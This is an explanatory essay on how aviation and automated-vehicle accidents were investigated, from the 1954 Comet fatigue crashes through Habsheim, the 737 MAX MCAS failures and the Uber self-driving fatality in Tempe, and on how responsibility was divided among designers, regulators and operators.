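On the morning of 10 January 1954, the crew of a BOAC Comet that had left Rome 20 minutes earlier were radioing the captain of another BOAC aircraft when their message stopped mid-sentence. People on Elba saw wreckage fall into the sea, part of it in flames. All 35 people on board died. The aircraft, G-ALYP, had flown the world's first scheduled jet passenger service.

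Charles Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering, chaired the committee that had to decide what to fix. With hardly any wreckage to examine, the members listed what might have broken the aircraft up:

- violent vibration of the control surfaces, known as flutter
- a gust strong enough to break the structure
- a fault in the powered controls
- fatigue, chiefly in the wing
- a sudden loss of cabin pressure, probably through a window panel
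- fire around the engines

They ordered inspections and modifications to deal with these possibilities. They had steel plate fitted around the turbines in case a blade broke off, although de Havilland had no record of that happening in an engine of this type.

The committee had good reason to look for fatigue in the wing rather than the cabin. Gusts bend a wing many times on every flight, whereas the cabin is pressurised only once. A test wing at the RAE had recently cracked after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours, while de Havilland's test cabin had survived 18,000 pressurisations.

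Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote that the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The method was thorough, but it could only address causes that someone had thought of. The Air Safety Board's advice to the minister was not really a second opinion, because Brabazon sat on both boards. Arnold Hall, the RAE director who would soon lead the investigation, was also a member of the Air Safety Board.

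The Royal Navy was meanwhile searching the seabed off Elba, using underwater television for the first time in such work. It raised the engines and the centre of the wing on 15 March. The engines reached de Havilland's works on 21 March. Comets began carrying passengers again two days later, while the front of the cabin was still underwater. Officials did not expect to recover much more, which partly explains why they didn't wait. The forensic engineer Sean Brady also writes of mounting commercial and political pressure to resume flights. That is plausible, though the British court of inquiry made no finding about it.

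### Naples

On 8 April, sixteen days after flights resumed, a Comet on charter to South African Airways disappeared near the top of its climb from Rome towards Cairo, with 21 people on board. It was lost off Naples, where the sea was about 1,000 metres deep, so salvage was hopeless. Investigators had to learn what they could about the crash from the wreckage of the earlier one off Elba.

The aircraft had spent an extra day in Rome while engineers traced a faulty fuel gauge, and during that work they found loose bolts in the left wing. Someone in London had refitted an inspection panel wrongly. The engineers tightened the bolts, and the court later decided that they had played no part. The court also heard much evidence about who might have had access to the aircraft in Rome, and thought it unlikely that any unauthorised person had. These findings made it less likely that something done in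 Rome explained both losses.

The Naples crash was also, in effect, a test of the Abell Committee's many modifications, and a Comet had been lost again despite them. Hall's staff reasoned that this seemed to rule out many of the causes the modifications addressed. This reasoning and the similarity between the two accidents turned their attention to fatigue in the cabin.

### The tank at Farnborough

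In metal fatigue, a tiny crack forms and grows a little with each cycle of loading until the remaining metal can't carry the load. The higher the stress, or force per unit area, the fewer cycles it takes before the metal fails. Some metals, such as steel, don't fatigue below a certain stress, but aluminium alloys generally have no such limit.

On 18 April, ten days after the Naples accident, Hall decided to test a whole Comet cabin for fatigue, as one of several lines of inquiry. The RAE used G-ALYU, a BOAC Comet that had already made about 1,230 pressurised flights. Its engineers pressurised the cabin with water instead of air. Compressed air stores so much energy that a bursting cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence of where the break began. Water hardly compresses, so the pressure falls as soon as a crack opens, and engineers can usually repair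 the structure and test it again.

The test went as follows:

1. Engineers enclosed the cabin in a tank, with the wings sticking out through the sides.
2. They filled the cabin and the tank together, so that the water outside balanced the weight of the water inside.
3. They pumped extra water from the tank into the cabin until the pressure difference matched that of a Comet at cruising height, then released it. This counted as one flight.
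4. During each cycle, hydraulic rams bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts.
5. After about every 1,000 flights they raised the pressure by a further third, to 11 pounds per square inch, as mechanics did when proving a cabin in service.

Each cycle lasted five minutes and represented a two-hour flight, according to the metallurgist Paul Withey's *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (2019). The tests began early in June. On 24 June, the date given in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, the cabin tore open from the corner of a window in the forward escape hatch. It had been through about 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, a little over six days of pumping, which brought its total to 3,057 by Withey's count. De Havilland had expected the cabin to last for 10,000 flights.

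Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, which showed that the crack had been open for several cycles before it spread suddenly, as a fatigue crack would be. The cabin also lasted somewhat longer in the tank than it would have in service, because the test left out engine vibration, rough airflow and the jolts of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service.

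But the Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Cabins built to the same drawings don't all last equally long, and experience suggested that at high stress the longest life might be at least nine times the shortest. If G-ALYU lasted three times as long as the shortest-lived cabin and a third as long as the longest-lived, cabins would fail after about 1,020 to 9,180 flights in the tank, which leaves the Naples aircraft just outside the range. Walker's correction lowers the range to between 830 and 7,500 flights, which includes both aircraft, but only near the bottom.

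Walter Tye of the Air Registration Board had a similar concern. He thought it improbable that two cabins would both fail so early. Part of the explanation is that the first cabins to fail in a fleet will naturally be weak ones. G-ALYU may also have been stronger than average. Even so, the tank test showed only that fatigue could destroy a Comet of that age. Investigators needed the wreckage to show that it had done so at Elba.

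### Finding the first crack

The engines were the easiest possible cause to rule out. One had lost its turbine disc, and the shafts of the other three had cracked in the same place. De Havilland's engine company suspected that the wing had pitched violently nose-down while all four were still running, and that the spinning discs, resisting the turn like gyroscopes, had bent their shafts. To test this, the company hung a running engine in a frame and let it swing like a pendulum. When the swing reached nearly 180° a second, the shaft broke in the same way, which showed that the engines had failed because the aircraft broke up.

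Fire, which the Abell Committee had thought the most likely cause, also turned out to be a result of the break-up. The centre of the wing had burned for about three minutes, roughly the time it would have taken to fall from 30,000 feet, while the front and rear of the cabin had not burned. Pathologists in Pisa found injuries from a sudden loss of pressure and concluded that the victims' burns came after death. Smears of cabin paint ran across the wings in a pattern that was possible only if the wings were still whole when pieces of cabin struck them, which meant that the cabin had burst first.

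To check this sequence, the RAE built 1/36-scale wooden models of the Comet, designed to break up near the wing, and launched them from a balloon. The pieces fell in a pattern much like that of the wreckage on the seabed. A cabin that burst in this way would probably also have thrown some large pieces clear, and these would have landed further back along the flight path, towards Rome, where nobody had looked. The searchers moved there on 6 July and had to trawl because the water was deeper.

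On 12 August an Italian fishing boat brought up a section of the cabin roof with two small windows that covered the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. The FAA history says this happened within hours of the start of the new search, but a diary in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report records a gap of 37 days. The FAA history also says the searchers chose the new area from the model's results. According to the court, the models confirmed how the aircraft had broken up, but the area was chosen after a wider review of the flight and of where the wreckage lay.

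The roof had split lengthwise through the corners of the two windows. Specialists found signs of fatigue next to the rear window, at the edge of a bolt hole. The court thought the break had probably begun there, though it could not be certain. The only other possible starting point was the opposite corner of the same window, where workers had accidentally cracked a reinforcing plate during manufacture, but no witness could find any fatigue there.

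### Why de Havilland's own test had misled

The rules required a proof test of the cabin at one and a third times the working pressure. De Havilland tested it to twice the working pressure, because both the company and the Air Registration Board believed that a cabin that survived this undamaged would never fail from fatigue in service. In July 1953, while new rules on fatigue were being drafted, De Havilland began repeatedly loading the front section used in those tests to the normal working pressure. The section lasted about 16,000 cycles, on top of 2,000 from earlier tests.

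The test section eventually failed on the rig after 18,000 cycles, from fatigue at the corner of a window. This was a kind of precursor to the failures in service. Engineers recorded it but weren't alarmed, because the section had lasted nearly twice the life they planned for.

The trouble lay in the earlier pressure tests. The load in a stretched sheet has to pass around any opening, which creates small regions of high stress, called stress concentrations, at the corners. After the tank failure, the RAE fixed strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near a similar window on the other side of G-ALYU. From the readings, it estimated a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the window's edge. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of metal, so the two figures didn't really conflict.

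De Havilland made a good argument against the higher figure. That figure implied a stress of 86,000 at the edge at twice the working pressure. The alloy broke at about 65,000, but the test section had not torn apart at that pressure.

The metal at the corners had stretched permanently instead of breaking. When the pressure was released, the rest of the skin sprang back and left these small patches slightly too long for their space. That greatly reduced the stress in them the next time the cabin was pressurised. Stretching metal permanently without heating it, called cold-working, also changes the metal itself. The FAA emphasises that change in the material, whereas the court's technical advisers emphasised the reduced stress. Under either explanation, de Havilland had made the corners more resistant to fatigue before measuring their fatigue life.

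No Comet in service had received this treatment. Brady writes that de Havilland tested every aircraft to twice the working pressure, but the court recorded that G-ALYU had never experienced more than one and a third times the working pressure. If every aircraft had been tested as Brady describes, the whole fleet might have lasted longer. The ordinary proving test did not reveal the fault either. The Elba aircraft passed one 60 days before it broke up, and the Naples aircraft passed one 52 days before it did.

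Cold-working may not account for the whole discrepancy. The FAA says it was largely responsible, but the court called it at least a partial explanation and said there could be no direct proof. The test section was also only 26 feet long, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end, close to the critical windows. The bulkhead and the short length would have changed the stresses around those windows, though nobody could say whether they raised or lowered them.

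A simpler weakness was that de Havilland had tested only one specimen. It lasted 18,000 cycles, about six times as long as G-ALYU, which lasted 3.4 times as long as the Naples aircraft. Multiplied together, those two factors account for the whole difference between the specimen's 18,000 cycles and the Naples aircraft's 900. Only the first factor is related to how de Havilland prepared its specimen, as the second is within the ordinary variation between cabins.

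### Square windows

The popular explanation of the crashes is that the Comet had square windows. UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes*, a page for engineering students, gives the usual version, in which cracks started at the windows' sharp corners and spread into the fuselage.

There is a good deal of truth in the story that square windows caused the Comet crashes. The court held that the fundamental cause was excessive stress around the corners of windows and other openings. But the opening that failed in the Elba crash was for a radio aerial in the roof, the one that failed in the tank test was in an escape hatch, and nobody knows where the break began in the Naples crash. Nobody has traced either crash to an ordinary passenger window. Duffey calls the square-windows story a media simplification and puts more weight on the cracked and repaired frame around the aerial windows, but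 that crack showed no fatigue, which counts against his view.

Withey offers a better alternative. He examined a replica of the fracture surface under an electron microscope and found what was probably a starter crack, about 1.5 millimetres long, at a defective bolt hole about 90 millimetres from the aerial window. De Havilland's workers had punched rivets through the skin rather than drilling holes first, and Withey argues that this left small cracks around the cabin that fatigue could enlarge.

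He then calculated how long such a crack would take to become fatal. The method is Paris's law, which dates from 1963, so nobody could have used it at the time. With Withey's values for the Comet's alloy, it says that

growth per flight = C × S⁵ × (πa)^(5/2)

where a is the length of the crack in metres, S is the change in stress on each flight in pascals, and C is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴¹. Adding up the growth from a starting length a₀ to a final length a₁ gives the number of flights:

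N = ⅔ × (a₀^(−3/2) − a₁^(−3/2)) ÷ (C × S⁵ × π^(5/2))

The calculated number of load cycles for a crack to grow from 1.5 to 165 millimetres under a stress of 128 million pascals is 1,272. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

An error of only 18 flights must be partly luck, because the result depends heavily on the assumed crack length and stress. If the starter crack was 1 millimetre long, the same formula gives about 2,340 flights, and if it was 2 millimetres, about 830. The stress matters even more, because the formula raises it to the fifth power. Withey's 128 million pascals comes from treating the fuselage as a plain tube, whereas the RAE had measured a general stress in the skin of only 69 million. With that figure, the formula gives about 28,000 flights. The stress near a window was presumably higher than the general level, though, so Withey's figure may not be far out.

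The starter crack and later tests on the Comet 2 are stronger evidence than the calculation. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* describes those tests. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, and its fatigue cracks began at rivet holes.

None of this contradicts the court's findings. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy, told the court that several places around the windows had "a readiness for fatigue failure", and that he saw no need to look for the exact defect that started it. Withey has more or less identified that defect. It helps explain why the crack started where it did, and it was dangerous despite its small size because the stress was high.

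### Lord Cohen's judgment

Lord Cohen, a senior judge, heard evidence on 22 days between 19 October and 24 November 1954, assisted by three technical advisers. The RAE based its case for fatigue at Elba on the tank test, the proof that the cabin had failed first, the resemblance between the two fractures, and the fact that it had ruled out the other defects it found as causes.

Cohen examined the rival theories in some detail. Bruno Jablonsky, who blamed the glued joints, had argued that in a fast climb the skin might become 60 or 70°C colder than the strips glued to it, straining the glue. Measurements in flight showed a difference of about 10°C, but Jablonsky replied that they were taken in steady cruising, not in a climb. Cohen accepted that this point had some force but rejected the theory on other grounds. The same glue had held in other de Havilland aircraft, and G-ALYU's joints were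 sound after 3,521 hours of flying. The failed joints Jablonsky had seen in the wreckage were also near the open end of the rear fuselage, which had hit the sea first.

Cohen reached no definite conclusion about the Naples crash. The height, the weather and the time since take-off were so similar in the two crashes that he thought it "at least possible" that they had the same cause. Officially, then, fatigue caused one Comet crash and may have caused another.

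Tests and wreckage could show that fatigue was sufficient to destroy a Comet and had probably done so at Elba, but not what de Havilland ought to have known in 1952. To judge that, Cohen had to rely on testimony about the engineering practice of the time. Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century, but the idea that a pressure cabin needed special protection against it reached de Havilland only around the middle of 1952, after the Comet had entered service.

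Some of the evidence at the inquiry counted against the company. Hall produced rough calculations that supported the higher stress at the window corners, and Cohen agreed that it would be useful for designers to apply such methods more widely. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, said he was aware that the earlier pressure tests might have lengthened the section's life, but had thought the margin large enough to cover it. The Comets in service were still so new that 18,000 cycles looked ample for the immediate future, and Cohen found the conclusion reasonable given what was known at the time.

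He also found nobody to blame for letting the Comets fly again in March. He said that it was not the practice in Britain or anywhere else to ground every aircraft of a type after one unexplained accident, and that there had been only one. He did not count the Calcutta break-up because the Indian court had given a cause for it. If the court had left the cause open, there would have been two unexplained break-ups when the minister made the decision, and the argument from normal practice would have been much weaker.

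Cohen judged everyone by what competent people generally did and believed. That standard is fair to individuals, but under it no one is at fault for a mistake that a whole profession shares. De Havilland's trust in the pressure test is a much better example of what Downer calls an epistemic accident than anything at Three Mile Island, because the experts had good grounds for that trust and none is known to have rejected the test beforehand.

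British regulators therefore changed the rules. During the hearings, the Air Registration Board announced that it would require makers of certain new aircraft types to provide at least two complete airframes, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. From July 1956, British regulations required fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests.

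## Recorded data when a computer shares control: the A320, the 737 MAX and the Uber test car

The Comets carried no flight recorders, so the RAE had to use smears of paint and falling wooden models to work out how the Elba aircraft broke up. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet problem, proposed recording the crew's voices and the instrument readings, and airliners now carry recorders for both. With a good recording, investigators can establish within days a sequence of events that once took months to infer. The recording helps less in deciding who was responsible, particularly when a computer and a person shared control, because each was reacting to the other.

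### Five seconds at Habsheim

The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. Moving the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. The computers also limit what the pilot can do. For example, they limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because the wing stalls if that angle gets too large. At 14.5° the software starts controlling the angle directly, and keeps it below 17.5° even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

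On 26 June 1988 an Air France A320 carrying 130 passengers, delivered two days earlier, flew over a small airfield at Habsheim in eastern France during an air show. The captain, Michel Asseline, who ran Air France's A320 training, planned to pass at 100 feet as slowly as the computers would allow. The aircraft instead passed at about 30 feet with its engines idling, hit the trees beyond the runway, sank into the forest and burned. Three passengers died.

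Officials cleared the aircraft the next day. The transport minister, Louis Mermaz, said that no available evidence cast doubt on how it had worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Early Findings Hint Pilot Error in Airbus Crash*. A prosecutor blamed Asseline for flying too low but did not completely rule out a technical failure. An Airbus official told reporters that the findings went "a long way toward vindicating the A-320" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The commission that Mermaz appointed to investigate the crash had not yet held its first full session. The French state's ownership of both Air France and Airbus's French partner also gave critics a reason for suspicion before any evidence was available to them.

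Technicians read the data recorder overnight, but eight seconds of their first printout were wrong, according to the *Final report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988* from the BEA, France's air accident bureau. The reading program had rejected four of those seconds and left them out of the printout. The faulty stretch ended about two seconds before Asseline pushed the throttles forward. The commission, which approved the report in November 1989, blamed a fold in the tape or some dust, and said that later readings recovered everything. Critics still alleged that somebody had cut four seconds from the recording, a claim that may have come partly from the first printout.

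Asseline and the first officer, Pierre Mazières, said immediately after the crash that they had called for full thrust and not got it. Investigators could check this against the engine speeds stored by the data recorder and the engine tones picked up by the cockpit voice recorder and by a spectator's video from the ground. All three showed the engines speeding up as soon as Asseline moved the throttles, a little over five seconds before the aircraft reached the trees.

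A jet engine gathers speed slowly from idle, so it can seem unresponsive even when it is working normally. Asseline's engines took four seconds to go from 29% to 67% of full fan speed, and only one more second to reach 83%. The certification rules implied a fan speed of 94% after eight seconds in those conditions, but Asseline had less time than that. Members of the commission who repeated the manoeuvre also felt that the engines were not responding, so Asseline's complaint was probably sincere, though wrong about the engines.

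He has disputed the finding ever since. He later said that he asked for thrust earlier than the recording shows, and that the computers stopped him from raising the nose. A Swiss forensic institute suggested that someone might have switched the recorders. Airbus replied in 1991 that one investigator working for the critics had misaligned the recordings after misunderstanding a marker for radio transmissions.

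Evidence from outside the recorders counts heavily against tampering. The recorded data matched the soundtrack of a stranger's video, which a forger would have had to take into account. The data also matched the wreckage, where the screw that sets the angle of the tailplane had stopped at about 4.5°, close to the last recorded value of 4.4°.

Asseline's argument about the nose is harder to test. The recorder stored most of the relevant values once a second, but an exact reconstruction would have needed about 40 readings a second. The commission therefore relied on a simulator and on test flights in another A320, which behaved very much as the crashed aircraft had. It also calculated that pulling the stick back sooner would have raised the nose further but added drag, and that the aircraft would not have cleared the trees unless Asseline had also applied power earlier. This is persuasive,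 but it relies on how A320s behave in general.

The commission also could not tell from the recordings whether Asseline had gone below 100 feet on purpose. The aircraft announced its height aloud as it descended, and Mazières told Asseline when they reached 100 feet. If Asseline had not meant to go lower, the commission thought he might have failed to take in the aircraft's announcements, which came over a loudspeaker and not through the pilots' headsets. He may also have thought he was higher than he was because the control tower was 40 feet high and he was used to towers of about 100 feet.

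The commission attributed the crash to a combination of low height, low speed, idling engines and late application of power, all of which resulted from the pilots' actions. But it also wrote that the A320's new features "may have inspired some overconfidence" in Asseline. In training, pilots had practised flying at the maximum angle with the engines already turning fast, so the aircraft climbed away at once. They had learned that the computers would prevent a stall, but the training had perhaps put too little emphasis on how poorly the aircraft would climb at that limit. Air France had also not given the crew a height or runway for the display, and its internal rules allowed passes at 100 feet when French regulations required 170.

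In 1997 a French court convicted both pilots, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club of involuntary manslaughter. Aviation Week's *Air France A320 Pilot Convicted Of Manslaughter In 1988 Crash* described Asseline's six-month sentence as vindicating Airbus's defence of the controls. An appeal court raised the sentence to ten months in 1998. The engine data did clear Airbus of the charge that the aircraft had failed to respond. The conviction adds little to Airbus's defence, because a court can find a pilot guilty of flying too low without asking whether his training had taught him to trust the aircraft too much.

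### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down, so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which can overcome a pilot pulling on the control column.

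The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. A fault in that vane could set off the following loop:

1. The vane reported a high angle of attack while the aircraft was flying normally.
2. If the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5°, over about nine seconds.
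3. The pilot pressed a switch on the control column to turn the stabiliser back, which also interrupted MCAS.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset itself.
5. The vane was still reporting a high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The crew could stop this by using two switches between the seats to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. But before the first accident, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

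On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left-hand vane reading about 21° too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Investigators could see the loop within days of divers recovering the data recorder. On 7 November the US regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to tell crews about the problem and remind them of the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The FAA had recognised the hazard quickly, but its remedy depended on pilots carrying out that procedure.

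So did much of the early public argument. The same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, a day earlier, and that crew had cut the power to the motor and landed safely. In November 2018 Boeing drew attention to this, and noted that the preliminary report did not state whether the pilots of the fatal flight had followed the procedure. The comparison was fair as far as it went. But there had been an extra pilot in the cockpit on the earlier flight, who helped to diagnose the trouble. That flight was also a precursor that reached nobody in time. As a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) relates, the crew reported the defect incompletely and mechanics did not cure it. (The KNKT is Indonesia's transport safety committee.)

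In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that MCAS, if left unchanged, could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency did not publish the estimate, and the public learned of it from a congressional hearing a year later. The FAA let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing rewrote the software, because it believed that crews who knew about the fault would handle it.

The estimate of 15 crashes, though alarming, was probably far too low. Spread evenly over, say, 30 years, it would mean one crash every two years in a fleet that would eventually number thousands. The next crash came after 132 days, when fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service.

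On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left-hand vane had failed just after take-off. The crew knew about the FAA's instructions and cut the power to the stabiliser. Because the engines were still at take-off thrust, the aircraft was by then flying too fast for the pilots to turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

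The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after most other regulators had done so. It cited satellite tracking that showed the two flights were similar. If that date marks recognition, it came 135 days after the Lion Air crash. Almost none of the delay was due to missing data, because the FAA had identified the mechanism within two weeks of that crash. Officials had misjudged how reliably pilots would interrupt the loop.

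Indonesia published its final report on 25 October 2019, 361 days after the accident. Bellamy (2019) noted that it has 322 pages and 89 findings but names no single cause. The report itself, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine contributing factors. Five concern how Boeing designed, certified and documented the aircraft, three concern the faulty sensor and the poor reporting of the previous day's trouble, and one concerns how the crew managed the emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a Florida repair shop had calibrated the sensor wrongly and that the FAA withdrew the shop's certificate on the day the report came out.

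The software fix suggests that the loop was avoidable. Boeing said that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues the redesign had to resolve.

In December 2015, before the 737 MAX was certified, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX also describes how Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and planned to downplay the software. The email resembles Bert Dunn's memo on the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, although Dunn proposed a remedy and the Boeing engineer only asked a question.

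### Three readings of the Ethiopian recorders

Both recorders from the Ethiopian aircraft survived in good condition, and the BEA read them in Paris. Investigators from three countries worked from the same data but could not agree on an account of the accident.

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. They gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading, as reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was a cause, but also thought the crew could have kept control by reducing thrust and making fuller use of the electric switches on the control column. Ethiopia left these comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.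 Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, later said that the Ethiopians had not adequately addressed the crew's performance, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023).

Both governments had an interest in the outcome, since Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is a major American company. The French criticism is harder to discount, because France is home to Boeing's main rival and the BEA still thought that the crew's actions had played a part, beginning before MCAS first activated. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the French and American bodies both accused Ethiopia of ignoring or suppressing information from the two recorders. They were right at least that a full report should have examined what the pilots did. It could have done so without blaming the pilots, since alarms were sounding throughout,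 some of them false, and Boeing had assumed a quicker and calmer response than most people could be expected to manage.

The investigators also disagreed about why the vane had failed. Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault. In further objections to the report's findings, the NTSB (2023) held that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The recorded data did not settle the disagreement, although they included the vane's readings and a signal from its heater, which changed seconds after take-off. The vane itself would have been better evidence, as the wreckage was in the Comet investigation.

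### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) calls it the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if the system failed.

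The car recorded not only what it did but also how its software classified the objects around it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object, which the software labels a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The label changes to "other", and the software treats the object as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
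| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "unknown", and the software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", now moving into the car's path, and steering can no longer avoid it |
| 0.2 | The car starts to slow gently and sounds an alarm |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. KPBS (2019) reports from the investigation that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

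Uber's engineers had also programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, because it sometimes braked hard for hazards that weren't there. In this crash, the delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the human driver had a chance to act. If a collision was then unavoidable, the car would not brake hard, even to reduce the impact.

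Some simple arithmetic shows what this cost. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber’s Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) gives the car's speed as 43 mph (19.2 metres a second) when it detected her and 39 mph when it hit her. A car braking at a rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from *v* to

√(v² − 2ad)

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 23 metres from the pedestrian. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 7 metres per second every second. Braking that hard from then would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph, or 22 mph if the brakes took two-tenths of a second to engage. Pedestrians are far less likely to die when hit at those speeds than at 39 mph. Braking from about 1.4 seconds before impact would have stopped the car just short of her. The software had been tracking her for four seconds by then, under various labels.

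Vasquez also had time to act. The police concluded that she had been watching a television talent show, *The Voice*, on her phone. She maintained that she had only been listening. The streaming company's records could show that the programme was playing, but not where she was looking. A camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, including just before the crash. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked just after it.

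The NTSB gave its verdict on 19 November 2019. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause is the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The board then named several contributing factors:

- Uber had assessed the risks poorly and supervised its drivers badly, and had done too little about the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.
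- Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona had not properly overseen the testing of automated cars.

Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and five months before the crash it had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one, Streetsblog USA reports. With two, one could watch the software while the other watched the road. Uber's test cars had already had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Most were minor, and in many of them another car had hit the test car from behind. Arizona had collected no safety data from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

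Prosecutors did not use most of this. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished, an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she became the only person convicted when she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

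Vasquez neglected her one task, but it was a task that people do badly, as the NTSB pointed out, and Uber had made it harder by removing the second driver. Sociologists call someone in her position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

### Dividing responsibility

In all these accidents the recordings established what happened and in what order, apart from a few details, which was enough for a counterfactual test. If the Lion Air sensor had been accurate, MCAS would not have activated. If the crew had cut the power to the stabiliser early on, as the previous day's crew had done, the aircraft would probably have landed. Vasquez could have prevented the Tempe death by watching the road, and so could Uber by letting the car brake. When changing any one of several factors would have prevented an accident, each factor counts as a cause,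 and the test does not show how to divide responsibility between them.

Courts and investigators have to use some other standard, such as who had a duty to act or who could most easily have acted. People can disagree about that even when they agree on the data. The clearest example is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had stalled the aircraft. Searchers recovered both recorders in 2011, and the judges in the two later trials had the same recordings. A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023. An appeal court reversed that verdict on 21 May 2026 (Ishara, 2026, *After 17 Years and Two Trials*). It held the two companies, which had both blamed the pilots, "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of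 €225,000 (The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*).

The latest rulings on the 737 MAX settle less about responsibility for the Ethiopian crash than they appear to. Blick's *Crash d'Ethiopian, Boeing condamné à 29 millions de dollars* reports that the first civil trial over either 737 MAX crash ended in November 2025 with an award of $28.45 million, and that in May 2026 another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. In August a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish-born UN employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Ryan's widow heard Boeing admit "100% responsibility" in open court.

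That admission was part of a 2021 agreement in which Boeing accepted sole liability for the Ethiopian crash and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. The juries therefore decided only how much Boeing should pay. They did not weigh the pilots' actions against the design, so their verdicts do not contradict what the French and American investigators said about the crew. In the criminal cases, a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX in 2022, and the prosecution of the company ended without a conviction in November 2025.

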